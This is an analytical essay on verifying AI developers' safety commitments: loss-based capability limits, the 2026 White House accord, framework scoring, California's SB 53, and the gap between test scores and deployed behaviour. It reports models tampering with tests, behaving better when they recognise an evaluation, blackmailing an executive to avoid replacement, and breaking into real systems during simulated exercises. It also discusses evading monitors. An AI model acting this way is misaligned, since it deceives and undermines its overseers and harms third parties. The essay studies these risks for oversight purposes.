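Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". A loss of 1.04 is a perplexity of 2.83, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. Testers use held-out text, which the model did not see in training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorizing the text.

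Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed in November 2026 that developers use this number as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI published its results on code from its internal codebase, going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The table lists Pachocki's main figures, along with the equivalent perplexity and the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the correct token.

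| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

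Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Once they reached the milestone, developers would set the next limit in the same way. Pachocki did not give a number for the first limit, but expected both new abilities and worse testing problems between 0.68 and 0.70.

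Models may reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, rather than almost three years. However, the data include only 13 models, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects the sharp bend is an artefact of the measurement. The blogger thezvi, who reports Ord's suspicion in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this possible but unlikely.

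### Weaknesses that Pachocki admitted

Pachocki's post concedes that losses are hard to compare between companies because they use different test and training data. Its chart of losses omits OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities. A loss limit based on OpenAI's codebase might likewise underestimate the abilities of a rival's model trained on less code.

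Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's tokens average four characters and another's average five, and their models predict each character equally well. If the first model has a loss of 0.8 per token, the second has a loss of 1.0, roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's scale. Measuring the loss per character or per byte removes this difference. Companies can also make a fair comparison by cooperating. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data using the same tokens and reported a loss of 0.819.

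Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Even a perfect model couldn't predict all text, so the loss has a floor above 0, and a given fall in loss represents a larger gain in ability as models approach that floor. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only 13% if it is 0.3. Developers who agree on a limit of 0.70 therefore don't know how large a gain in ability they are allowing.

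Predicting the next token is also not a task that anyone cares about for its own sake. Pachocki answers that reductions in loss have repeatedly brought abilities nobody was testing for, but also says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Thezvi adds that losses and abilities have both improved over time, so they would correlate to some extent even if one had little effect on the other. The jump in mathematics at a loss of 0.76 is striking, but it is a single case, and OpenAI changed other things about its models over the same period.

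The most serious weakness of training loss as a limit, which Pachocki concedes, is that it does not measure progress outside pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without changing its pretraining loss.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Kaplan published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he also described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

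Kaplan compared the training losses with a capability index to show how much training loss misses. Epoch AI, a research organisation, produces such an index by combining results from many tests into one score per model, and Anthropic maintains its own version. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures from Kaplan's post.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
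|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement never to go below a training loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, and allowed o3, at 0.902, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. No loss limit could have stopped o3 while allowing GPT-4.5, because any limit low enough to allow GPT-4.5 would also have allowed o3. o3 also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

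These gaps are large. The best models on Epoch AI's public index have improved by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If Anthropic's scale is similar, 12 points is about ten months of progress at the frontier. The two versions give similar scores to the models for which they can be compared, with Epoch AI putting o1 at about 142.7 and o3 at about 147.1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have different scores (130, 133 and 140) at nearly identical losses.

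Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate the training loss. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, he argues that they could change training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. For example, a developer could save documents that resemble the test data for a later training stage, after the official measurement. Pachocki acknowledges in his post that the boundary between stages is already blurred.

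Under Goodhart's law, perplexity's past reliability as a measure of capability is weak evidence that it would stay reliable under a limit. Pachocki points out that many research teams have worked hard to lower perplexity, and that doing so has continued to produce more capable models. But those teams had no reason to make their models look worse, as a developer close to the threshold would. An auditor could make cheating harder by choosing fresh test text and briefly training the model on similar material before measuring, but would need access to the model.

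The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. For example, a model rewarded for passing a software test may learn to tamper with the test. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan also cites lower misalignment scores for models with more pretraining, though models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the comparison. A loss limit could do harm in the same way that rewards for measured care can, by shifting effort to a less safe activity that nobody measures. A voluntary pause in pretraining carries some of the same risk. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports one such delay at Anthropic, of at least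 six weeks.

### Loss as one limit among several

Kaplan's examples are a decisive objection to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The examples also date from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI was getting most of its progress from later stages of training. Thezvi observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Loss was a poor guide to capability in the first period and seems to have been a much better one in 2026. But a limit on loss could give developers a reason to concentrate on reinforcement learning again, which would make loss a poor guide once more.

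Kaplan recommends tracking several other things alongside loss:

- the capabilities of the finished model, with an index such as Epoch AI's
- the model's ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Kaplan would combine these with a waiting period before developers use a new frontier model to build its successor, and with outside auditors who work inside the company. Lorica similarly argues that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

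A capability index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but it has weaknesses that loss does not. Its tests become useless and must be replaced once models get nearly everything right, and they cover only the abilities somebody thought to test. An index score is also available only after a model has finished most of its training, when the developer may already be using it. Developers can forecast loss from smaller training runs, so a limit on loss can stop a large run before it starts.

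Loss also reflects improvements in pretraining methods that a compute threshold would miss. If AI systems discover much better methods, as Pachocki thinks could happen as early as 2027, a developer could build a far more capable model without using more compute, but loss would fall. In a personal comment that thezvi quotes, a METR employee considered perplexity much better than compute for this reason, but was unsure that it was exactly the right measure.

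The best argument for including loss is that it can indicate what a model might become. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training draws them out. On this view, GPT-4.5's low loss was a sign of potential that its developer had not yet exploited, and stopping it before o3 would have been less perverse than it looks. Kaplan accepts a related point, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. If a limit is meant to keep models from becoming too capable for their monitors, pretraining loss is relevant even when the finished model's test scores are unremarkable.

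Developers could combine the two kinds of measure by agreeing to stop for review if a model's loss falls below 0.89 or its capability index rises above 145. GPT-4.5 would meet the first condition and o3 the second, while GPT-4o and o1 would meet neither. A developer that moved its effort into reinforcement learning, or made its loss look worse, could then avoid review only by also keeping its test scores down. However, the rule would stop GPT-4.5 while allowing o1, which scored 5.5 points higher. Whether that is a mistake depends on how capable GPT-4.5 could have become with the reinforcement learning that o1 received.

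## Published policies, hired auditors and other procedural evidence

Outsiders checking whether a developer keeps its safety commitments often lack measurements of its models or hardware, such as loss, compute and chip locations. They may see only whether the company has published a policy, hired an auditor or set up a committee. This procedural evidence shows that someone took a prescribed step. It can be very reliable, since anyone can check whether a policy is on a company's website, but it does not show how the company's models behave.

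### The White House accord

The most prominent current case is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which US president Donald Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company committed to four layers of controls and audits:

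- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as intended), and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this and receives the reports

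Only the first of these directly concerns what models do. The other three concern who checks the controls.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the task force that Trump set up after the signing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five deadlines from that meeting, three on 31 December 2026 and two on 31 January 2027.

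### What meeting each deadline would show

By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety. Judging by their published policies, this would be new for some signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined companies' policies for managing severe risks from their models and found no mention of internal audit in those of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia. An organisation chart would show that the team exists, but not whether it can see what the company's agents are doing or whether anyone has to listen when it objects to a release.

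The companies must also hire an external auditor by 31 December. A signed contract would prove this, but an auditor who signs it that day will not have examined anything yet, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditor's job has become less clear. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. In its December statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House says the team and the auditor are to "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from watching live systems to reading reports.

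The third step due on 31 December is to announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls. A roadmap describes future conduct, so it is useful mainly because outsiders can check in six months whether the company has kept to it. The wording of the promise has changed here too. The accord referred to models accessing systems in "unintended" ways, but the December statement refers to "unexpected" ways. If a developer's tests predict that an agent will break into an outside server once in 10,000 runs, such a break-in would be unintended but expected.

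By 31 January, companies must have minimum internal standards for these controls. This deadline is the closest to the target behaviour, because a good standard could require a monitor to cover 99% of agent runs and a person to review every alert within an hour. But the standards are internal, and one that required only "appropriate monitoring" would also meet the deadline. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly supports the accord, asks which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are "robust", as the accord requires.

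The last deadline is the least binding, because companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. A company whose committee first meets in March has therefore not clearly broken its commitment. A committee that meets on time will probably have no audit findings to read, because its auditor may have started only weeks earlier, but it could confirm that the team, contract, roadmap and standards exist.

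A company could therefore meet all five deadlines while its agents regularly broke into other companies' systems. Meeting them would also do little to distinguish careful signatories from careless ones, since all six can easily afford an auditor and a committee. A missed deadline would be more informative, because a company that can't hire an auditor in three months is probably making little effort to comply.

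The accord requires more than its deadlines cover. To find out whether controls work, an auditor would have to examine what models do despite them. The deadlines cover hiring the auditor because it is much easier to set a date for a contract than for a finding. If officials announced in February that all six companies were complying with the accord, based on these five steps, they would be substituting completion of the steps for compliance.

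### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's official policies and what it does or achieves. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds in 2012. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does not serve its purpose.

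American trucking has had both problems: first drivers falsified their logbooks, and then, once electronic devices had improved compliance, crashes did not clearly fall.

Some AI developers have not carried out their safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's safety framework committed it to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so.

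Means-ends decoupling is harder to notice. Suppose a developer's policy says that an automated monitor will scan every agent session and that staff will review every alert within 24 hours. Over a year the agents commit 1,000 break-ins. The monitor scans every session but flags only 300 of the break-ins, and staff review all 300 on time. The developer has followed its policy but missed 700 break-ins.

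Bromley and Powell argued that this second kind becomes more common as outsiders demand more evidence of compliance. Organisations that expect a check are more likely to do what their policies say, but they also put effort into activities that are easy to document, whether or not these achieve much. If the same holds for AI developers, audits should lead to fewer policies that exist only on paper and more procedures that are well documented but of unknown value.

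### How outsiders score developers

Researchers without access to a developer's records can still score what it publishes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight promises in a 2023 White House agreement into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently scored 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if the researchers found enough documentation and zero otherwise. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

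A zero can therefore mean that the company did nothing, that it acted and kept quiet, or that the researchers missed the right page. This matters most for security. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the average was 17%. But a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief, so some of the silence is probably prudent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right. Only five companies scored above zero and none got more than two points out of three, so the average can't exceed 21%.)

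Some of the points are just as hard to interpret. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but eight of the 16 do not make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although, according to the study, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

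The indicators for sharing information are more revealing, because they range from joining a group to disclosing information. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up, which counted as having a forum for sharing information. Seven had a forum that shares information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Anyone who judged companies by membership alone would have concluded that all 16 shared information.

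Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion, for example, is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Scores on each criterion run from 0%, if the framework does not mention the matter, to 100% for exemplary treatment, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers each scored different criteria, and two more reviewed all the scores.

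The median company scored 18%. A framework that combined the best treatment of each criterion from all 12 would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The table gives the results for the eight companies that appear in both studies.

| Company | Score for the 2023 White House promises | Score for the safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
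| Google | 77% | 20% (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

OpenAI's two scores differ by 50 points mainly because the studies measure different things. One gives a full point for meeting a minimum, while the other compares a young industry with industries that have had decades of practice. Neither score measures the percentage of its promises that OpenAI keeps.

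The two rankings agree fairly well, but both studies measure what companies publish. Like the two counts of trips from Facebook and O2, they could agree and still both be wrong about how the companies behave. A scorer who considers other evidence can get a different order. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

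A score for a framework mostly measures how detailed and firm the company's promises are. In August 2025, xAI published a new version of its framework that replaced "would" with "may" in its commitments and dropped a promise of external testing. Its scores fell on several criteria, whether or not its practice had changed. A company can also score well for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and suggest that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. This might help explain why G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%. Another possible reason is that SaferAI, the organisation where the researchers did the study, had helped write G42's framework.

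These scores are better evidence about whether anyone could detect a company breaking its commitments. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining an acceptable level of risk in terms that outsiders can verify. If a company's framework commits it only to keeping risk "acceptable", even an auditor with full access has nothing definite to check.

### Reviews of compliance

Only someone who can see inside a company can find out whether it follows its safety framework. In a third-party compliance review, an independent reviewer assesses this for the company as a whole. Homewood and colleagues, in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also note that the reviews can create security risks, cost money and damage the company's reputation.

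A review's value depends on its design. Homewood and colleagues set out options from "minimalist" to "comprehensive" for who conducts the review, what information they use, how they assess compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect decisions, and when the review takes place. Timing alone can make a large difference. If a company skips a required test in March and the reviewer finds out in December, the model has already been in use for nine months. A review required before each release can find the skipped test in time to stop the model from being released.

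Anthropic's framework of May 2025 promised third-party reviews about once a year, which earned it 75% on external audit from Stelling and colleagues. But it limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In the example of the 1,000 break-ins, such a reviewer would check whether staff had examined the 300 alerts on time, and would have no reason to look for the other 700. (Anthropic replaced this framework in February 2026, after the assessment had closed.)

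A reviewer can establish with near certainty whether a test took place before a release, but can be much less certain whether the model is safe. A company that pays for a firm conclusion may therefore reasonably limit the review to procedure. But a customer who reads that an independent review found no violations may take this as a finding about the models' safety.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish two further questions that an audit can answer besides whether the company followed its framework: whether its safeguards work, and whether it identified and assessed the risks correctly. The accord's external auditors are supposed to answer the first of these two, which makes the accord more ambitious on this point than the reviews that Anthropic promised in 2025. The public may still not learn the answers. None of the 12 frameworks committed the company to let outside evaluators write their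 reports independently and without suppression. (An auditor's access and independence matter a great deal here, and a later section takes them up.)

### What California can check

California has turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. Its frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model above the law's compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and it must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of such models. A developer that breaks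 its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Officials can easily check that these documents exist and arrived on time, but checking whether they are true is harder because SB 53 does not require an outside audit or create a power to inspect a developer. The framework only has to describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, concludes that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

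Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe the law as one under which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They also see it as a first step, and want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. ARI's description, that officials mostly have to read what the companies send them, is closer to the text of the current law.

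SB 53's whistleblower rules are probably its best means of verification, because safety employees can see whether the company follows its framework and hardly any outsider can. The law forbids developers to punish employees who report violations of it to the attorney general, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a violation has to rely on other laws.

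Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These reports could start an outcome record, but the definition of an incident is narrow. With one exception, an incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's database and hurt nobody would usually not qualify. The state will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, but these could be zero even in a year with hundreds of such break-ins.

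### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early accusation under SB 53 depended on the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

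OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. It judged from proxy tests that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this.

An official who had to decide the case would first have to decide what a sentence in OpenAI's framework means, because the release complies with the framework on one reading and violates it on the other. The official would then have to decide whether the proxy tests were good enough to show that the model lacked this autonomy. Watching the model would not decide the case, because it could have behaved well or badly after its release under either reading.

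Disputes like this give developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks. A company that promises to test every model for 30 days can face a penalty for testing one for 20, but it would be much harder to penalise if it had promised only to test "as appropriate". SB 53 offsets this a little by requiring developers that weaken their frameworks to publish a justification. xAI's change from "would" to "may" came a month before the governor signed the law, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for it.

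### Promises about pace

For some promises, outsiders don't even have a document to check. Anthropic delayed a pretraining run in 2026 by at least six weeks, and Dario Amodei described the delay in a November essay as part of the company's effort to slow down. To verify it, an outsider would need to know when the run would otherwise have started. If the run begins in January, it might have been ready in November, or the chips might not have arrived until late December. Anthropic could also have used the chips for reinforcement learning during those six weeks, in which case its models may have improved even though it kept its promise.

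Waiting periods, which Jared Kaplan recommends before developers use a new model to build its successor, have a similar problem. Suppose a developer promises to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model. Training has several stages that can continue almost until release, so somebody has to decide which day it finished. A developer in a hurry could call the model unfinished, use it for research for two months, and then begin the 14-day wait.

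An auditor who could read the logs of every job on the developer's chips could check most of this. Everyone else has to rely on the company's word, and on the consequences of being caught to deter it from lying. Those consequences may be substantial, because SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

### The case for procedural evidence

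Regulators in most industries rely heavily on procedural evidence, for good reasons. Within minutes, anyone can verify a step like publishing a framework, and there is little room for argument about the result. Steps can also be easier to enforce than behaviour. For example, oil tanker owners were much more likely to install required equipment than operators were to keep to the limit on discharges at sea.

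A step is especially good evidence when it physically restricts the behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the Claude models that got into outside systems did so after reaching the internet from test environments. An inspector who confirms that a developer's test machines have no internet connection therefore learns a great deal about whether agents on those machines can break into other companies. Confirming that the developer has a written policy against break-ins reveals very little about this, although a checklist would record both measures as completed steps.

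Procedures also leave records that can help outsiders judge, after an incident, whether the company foresaw the risk. The Cato Institute argues that an audited company's files would help courts tell recklessness from a true accident or from a risk that nobody in the industry had recognised. Internal emails have already had a similar use. Duball cites a New York Times report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the incident at Hugging Face.

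Public promises can create legal liability too, even when they are voluntary. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish companies that publicly sign the accord and then break it. It is unclear whether the FTC would do so. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump left the FTC out when he named the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, although its chairman helps to lead the new task force. The Cato Institute also asks whether a positive audit would keep the government from taking a company to court. If so, a company could defend bad conduct with evidence of good procedure.

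The strongest argument for looking at procedure is that good outcomes can be luck. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.5% chance of a disaster each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. The chance of a year without a disaster is then 99.5% for the first and 98% for the second, a likelihood ratio of only 1.015. Now suppose that 90% of careful developers have outsiders test their safeguards before each release, and 30% of careless ones do. Learning that a developer does this has a likelihood ratio of 3, which makes it as strong as the evidence from about 72 years without a disaster.

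The advantage shrinks if careless developers learn to take the same step. If 80% of them have outsiders test their safeguards, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, which is about as much evidence as eight years without a disaster. If all developers do so because a rule requires it, the ratio is 1. A verifier should therefore look for steps that careless developers would find hard to copy. Hiring an auditor costs a careful company and a careless one about the same, but letting the auditor publish everything it finds does much more harm to the careless one.

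## Tests and monitoring signals as evidence of what a deployed model does

Testing a model gives more direct evidence of its conduct than any policy or contract does, because testers give the model a task and record what it does. After release, the developer can also use monitors, which are usually other AI models that read an agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and raise an alert when something looks wrong. But test scores and alert rates are still proxies, and both can improve while the model's conduct gets worse.

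### From a test score to a rate in use

Suppose a developer runs an agent through 1,000 staged tasks and records violations in four of them, a score of 0.4%. To conclude that the agent will commit violations in 0.4% of real sessions, the developer has to assume that the tests contain the right mix of situations, that the agent behaves the same way under test as in use, and that the scorer notices every violation. If any of these assumptions is false, the score needs a correction:

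rate in use = score × (1/d) × b × (u/t)

Here d is the share of violations that the scorer detects, and b is the agent's violation rate in real use divided by its rate in the same situation under test. The last term corrects for the mix of situations: u is the share of real sessions that involve a risky situation, and t is the share of tests that do. (The formula assumes that the scorer raises no false alarms and that violations happen only in the risky situation.)

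If the scorer detects half of all violations and the agent misbehaves twice as often when nobody is testing it, the first two corrections raise the rate from 0.4% to 1.6%. But testers deliberately choose hard cases. If 20% of the tests involve a risky situation and only 2% of real sessions do, the third correction divides the rate by ten, to 0.16%. The original score was therefore too high, even though the agent behaved better during testing and the scorer missed half of the violations.

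A score of zero can't be corrected this way, because multiplying it still gives zero. The tester has to correct the upper bound that a clean sample allows, about 3/n, instead. If the tests never include the risky situation, t is zero and the formula has no answer.

The scorer can also fail by recording the wrong thing. Many science benchmarks mark only the final answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that such a benchmark cannot distinguish a model that derived the answer from one that guessed and checked until something fitted. It conjectures that training with the same criterion encourages guessing and checking, since guessing always earns at least as much reward as giving up.

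### Volkswagen's emissions software

Diesel cars provide a clear case of behaviour that changed under test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. Two of them, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, met the nitrogen oxide limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre in the California regulator's laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so hills and traffic could not explain the Volkswagen results.

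Volkswagen recalled the cars and said it had fixed them, but the regulator tested them again and found that they still emitted too much. The company admitted in September 2015 that software was the cause, after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, the software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether the car was in a laboratory, and ran the emission controls fully only when the car was there. Volkswagen had installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

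The laboratory's instruments worked correctly, but the test was misleading because b was at least 15 for the Jetta. Repeating it a thousand times would have produced a thousand passes. A pass also gave no evidence of compliance, since a car with the software was as likely to pass as a compliant one.

The European Union's remedy was to test cars on public roads. It had been preparing the tests since 2011, and they became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A technician attaches instruments to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through town, countryside and motorway. At first, the rules let diesels emit up to 2.1 times their laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, partly because the road instruments were less precise than those in the laboratory.

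On-road testing reduces the problem of software that recognises the laboratory, as well as a more ordinary one. Even without such software, engineers can tune a car to do well in the narrow range of speeds and temperatures that a laboratory test covers. In the formula, this second problem is a fault in the mix of situations rather than in b, but a regulator who sees only laboratory results can't tell the two apart. Road tests don't eliminate either problem, because the rules still limit the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that count.

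### Models that recognise tests

A model can learn from its training data what tests look like, without its developer writing software to detect them the way Volkswagen did. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. If one test item and one real-use item were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test item as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

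Newer models often suggest, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a November study in which OpenAI searched the written reasoning of six models for such suspicions. Depending on the model, they appeared in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures cover only suspicions that a model wrote down, so the models may have recognised more tests.

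OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, although the two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. The simplest explanation is that they behave equally well, but the scores alone can't rule out that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves slightly worse and hides it slightly better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon raises a similar difficulty. Its evaluation awareness is much higher than before, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, and there is evidence in both directions on how much this affects the results. In one case the model decided against a piece of sabotage because, it wrote, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The outcome was good, but the model was avoiding exposure, which is the wrong reason, so the case is weak evidence about what it would do if it expected no paper.

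The same doubt applies to the lower misalignment scores that Kaplan reported for models with more pretraining, since test awareness alone could lower a score substantially. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, its score is 8.2%. A successor with the same dispositions that recognises 80% of tests would score 2.8%, and the drop would look like progress in alignment.

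The size of b therefore matters, and a few experiments give some evidence about it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to prevent its own replacement. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. If those were its true rates, b would be about 8.5. But the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written, so a third factor might have affected both its statement and its choice. Anthropic used a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reducing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests, which is better evidence that awareness of being tested had been improving the scores.

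One answer to this problem is to build tests from real use, much as the EU moved emissions tests onto real roads. OpenAI scores its models on Production Benchmarks, sets of conversations that represent challenging examples from production data. These conversations contain fewer clues that they are tests, because real users wrote them. But the failure rate on them is not the failure rate across all use, because they represent only challenging cases. If a model fails 3% of these conversations and one real conversation in 1,000 is that hard, those failures would make up about 0.003% of all conversations.

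Replaying real use as a test is much harder for agents. A tester can replay a user's message exactly, but once an agent's actions differ from those in the original run, somebody has to invent the responses of the servers, files and websites it touches. The agent can sometimes tell from these invented responses that it is being tested.

### Real break-ins during simulated exercises

The usual concern about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better in tests than in deployment. In 2026, several Claude models instead caused real harm during exercises that their instructions described as simulations. Anthropic analysed the cases that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

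Four models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The break-ins happened over seven runs of exercises built by an outside company, each run lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

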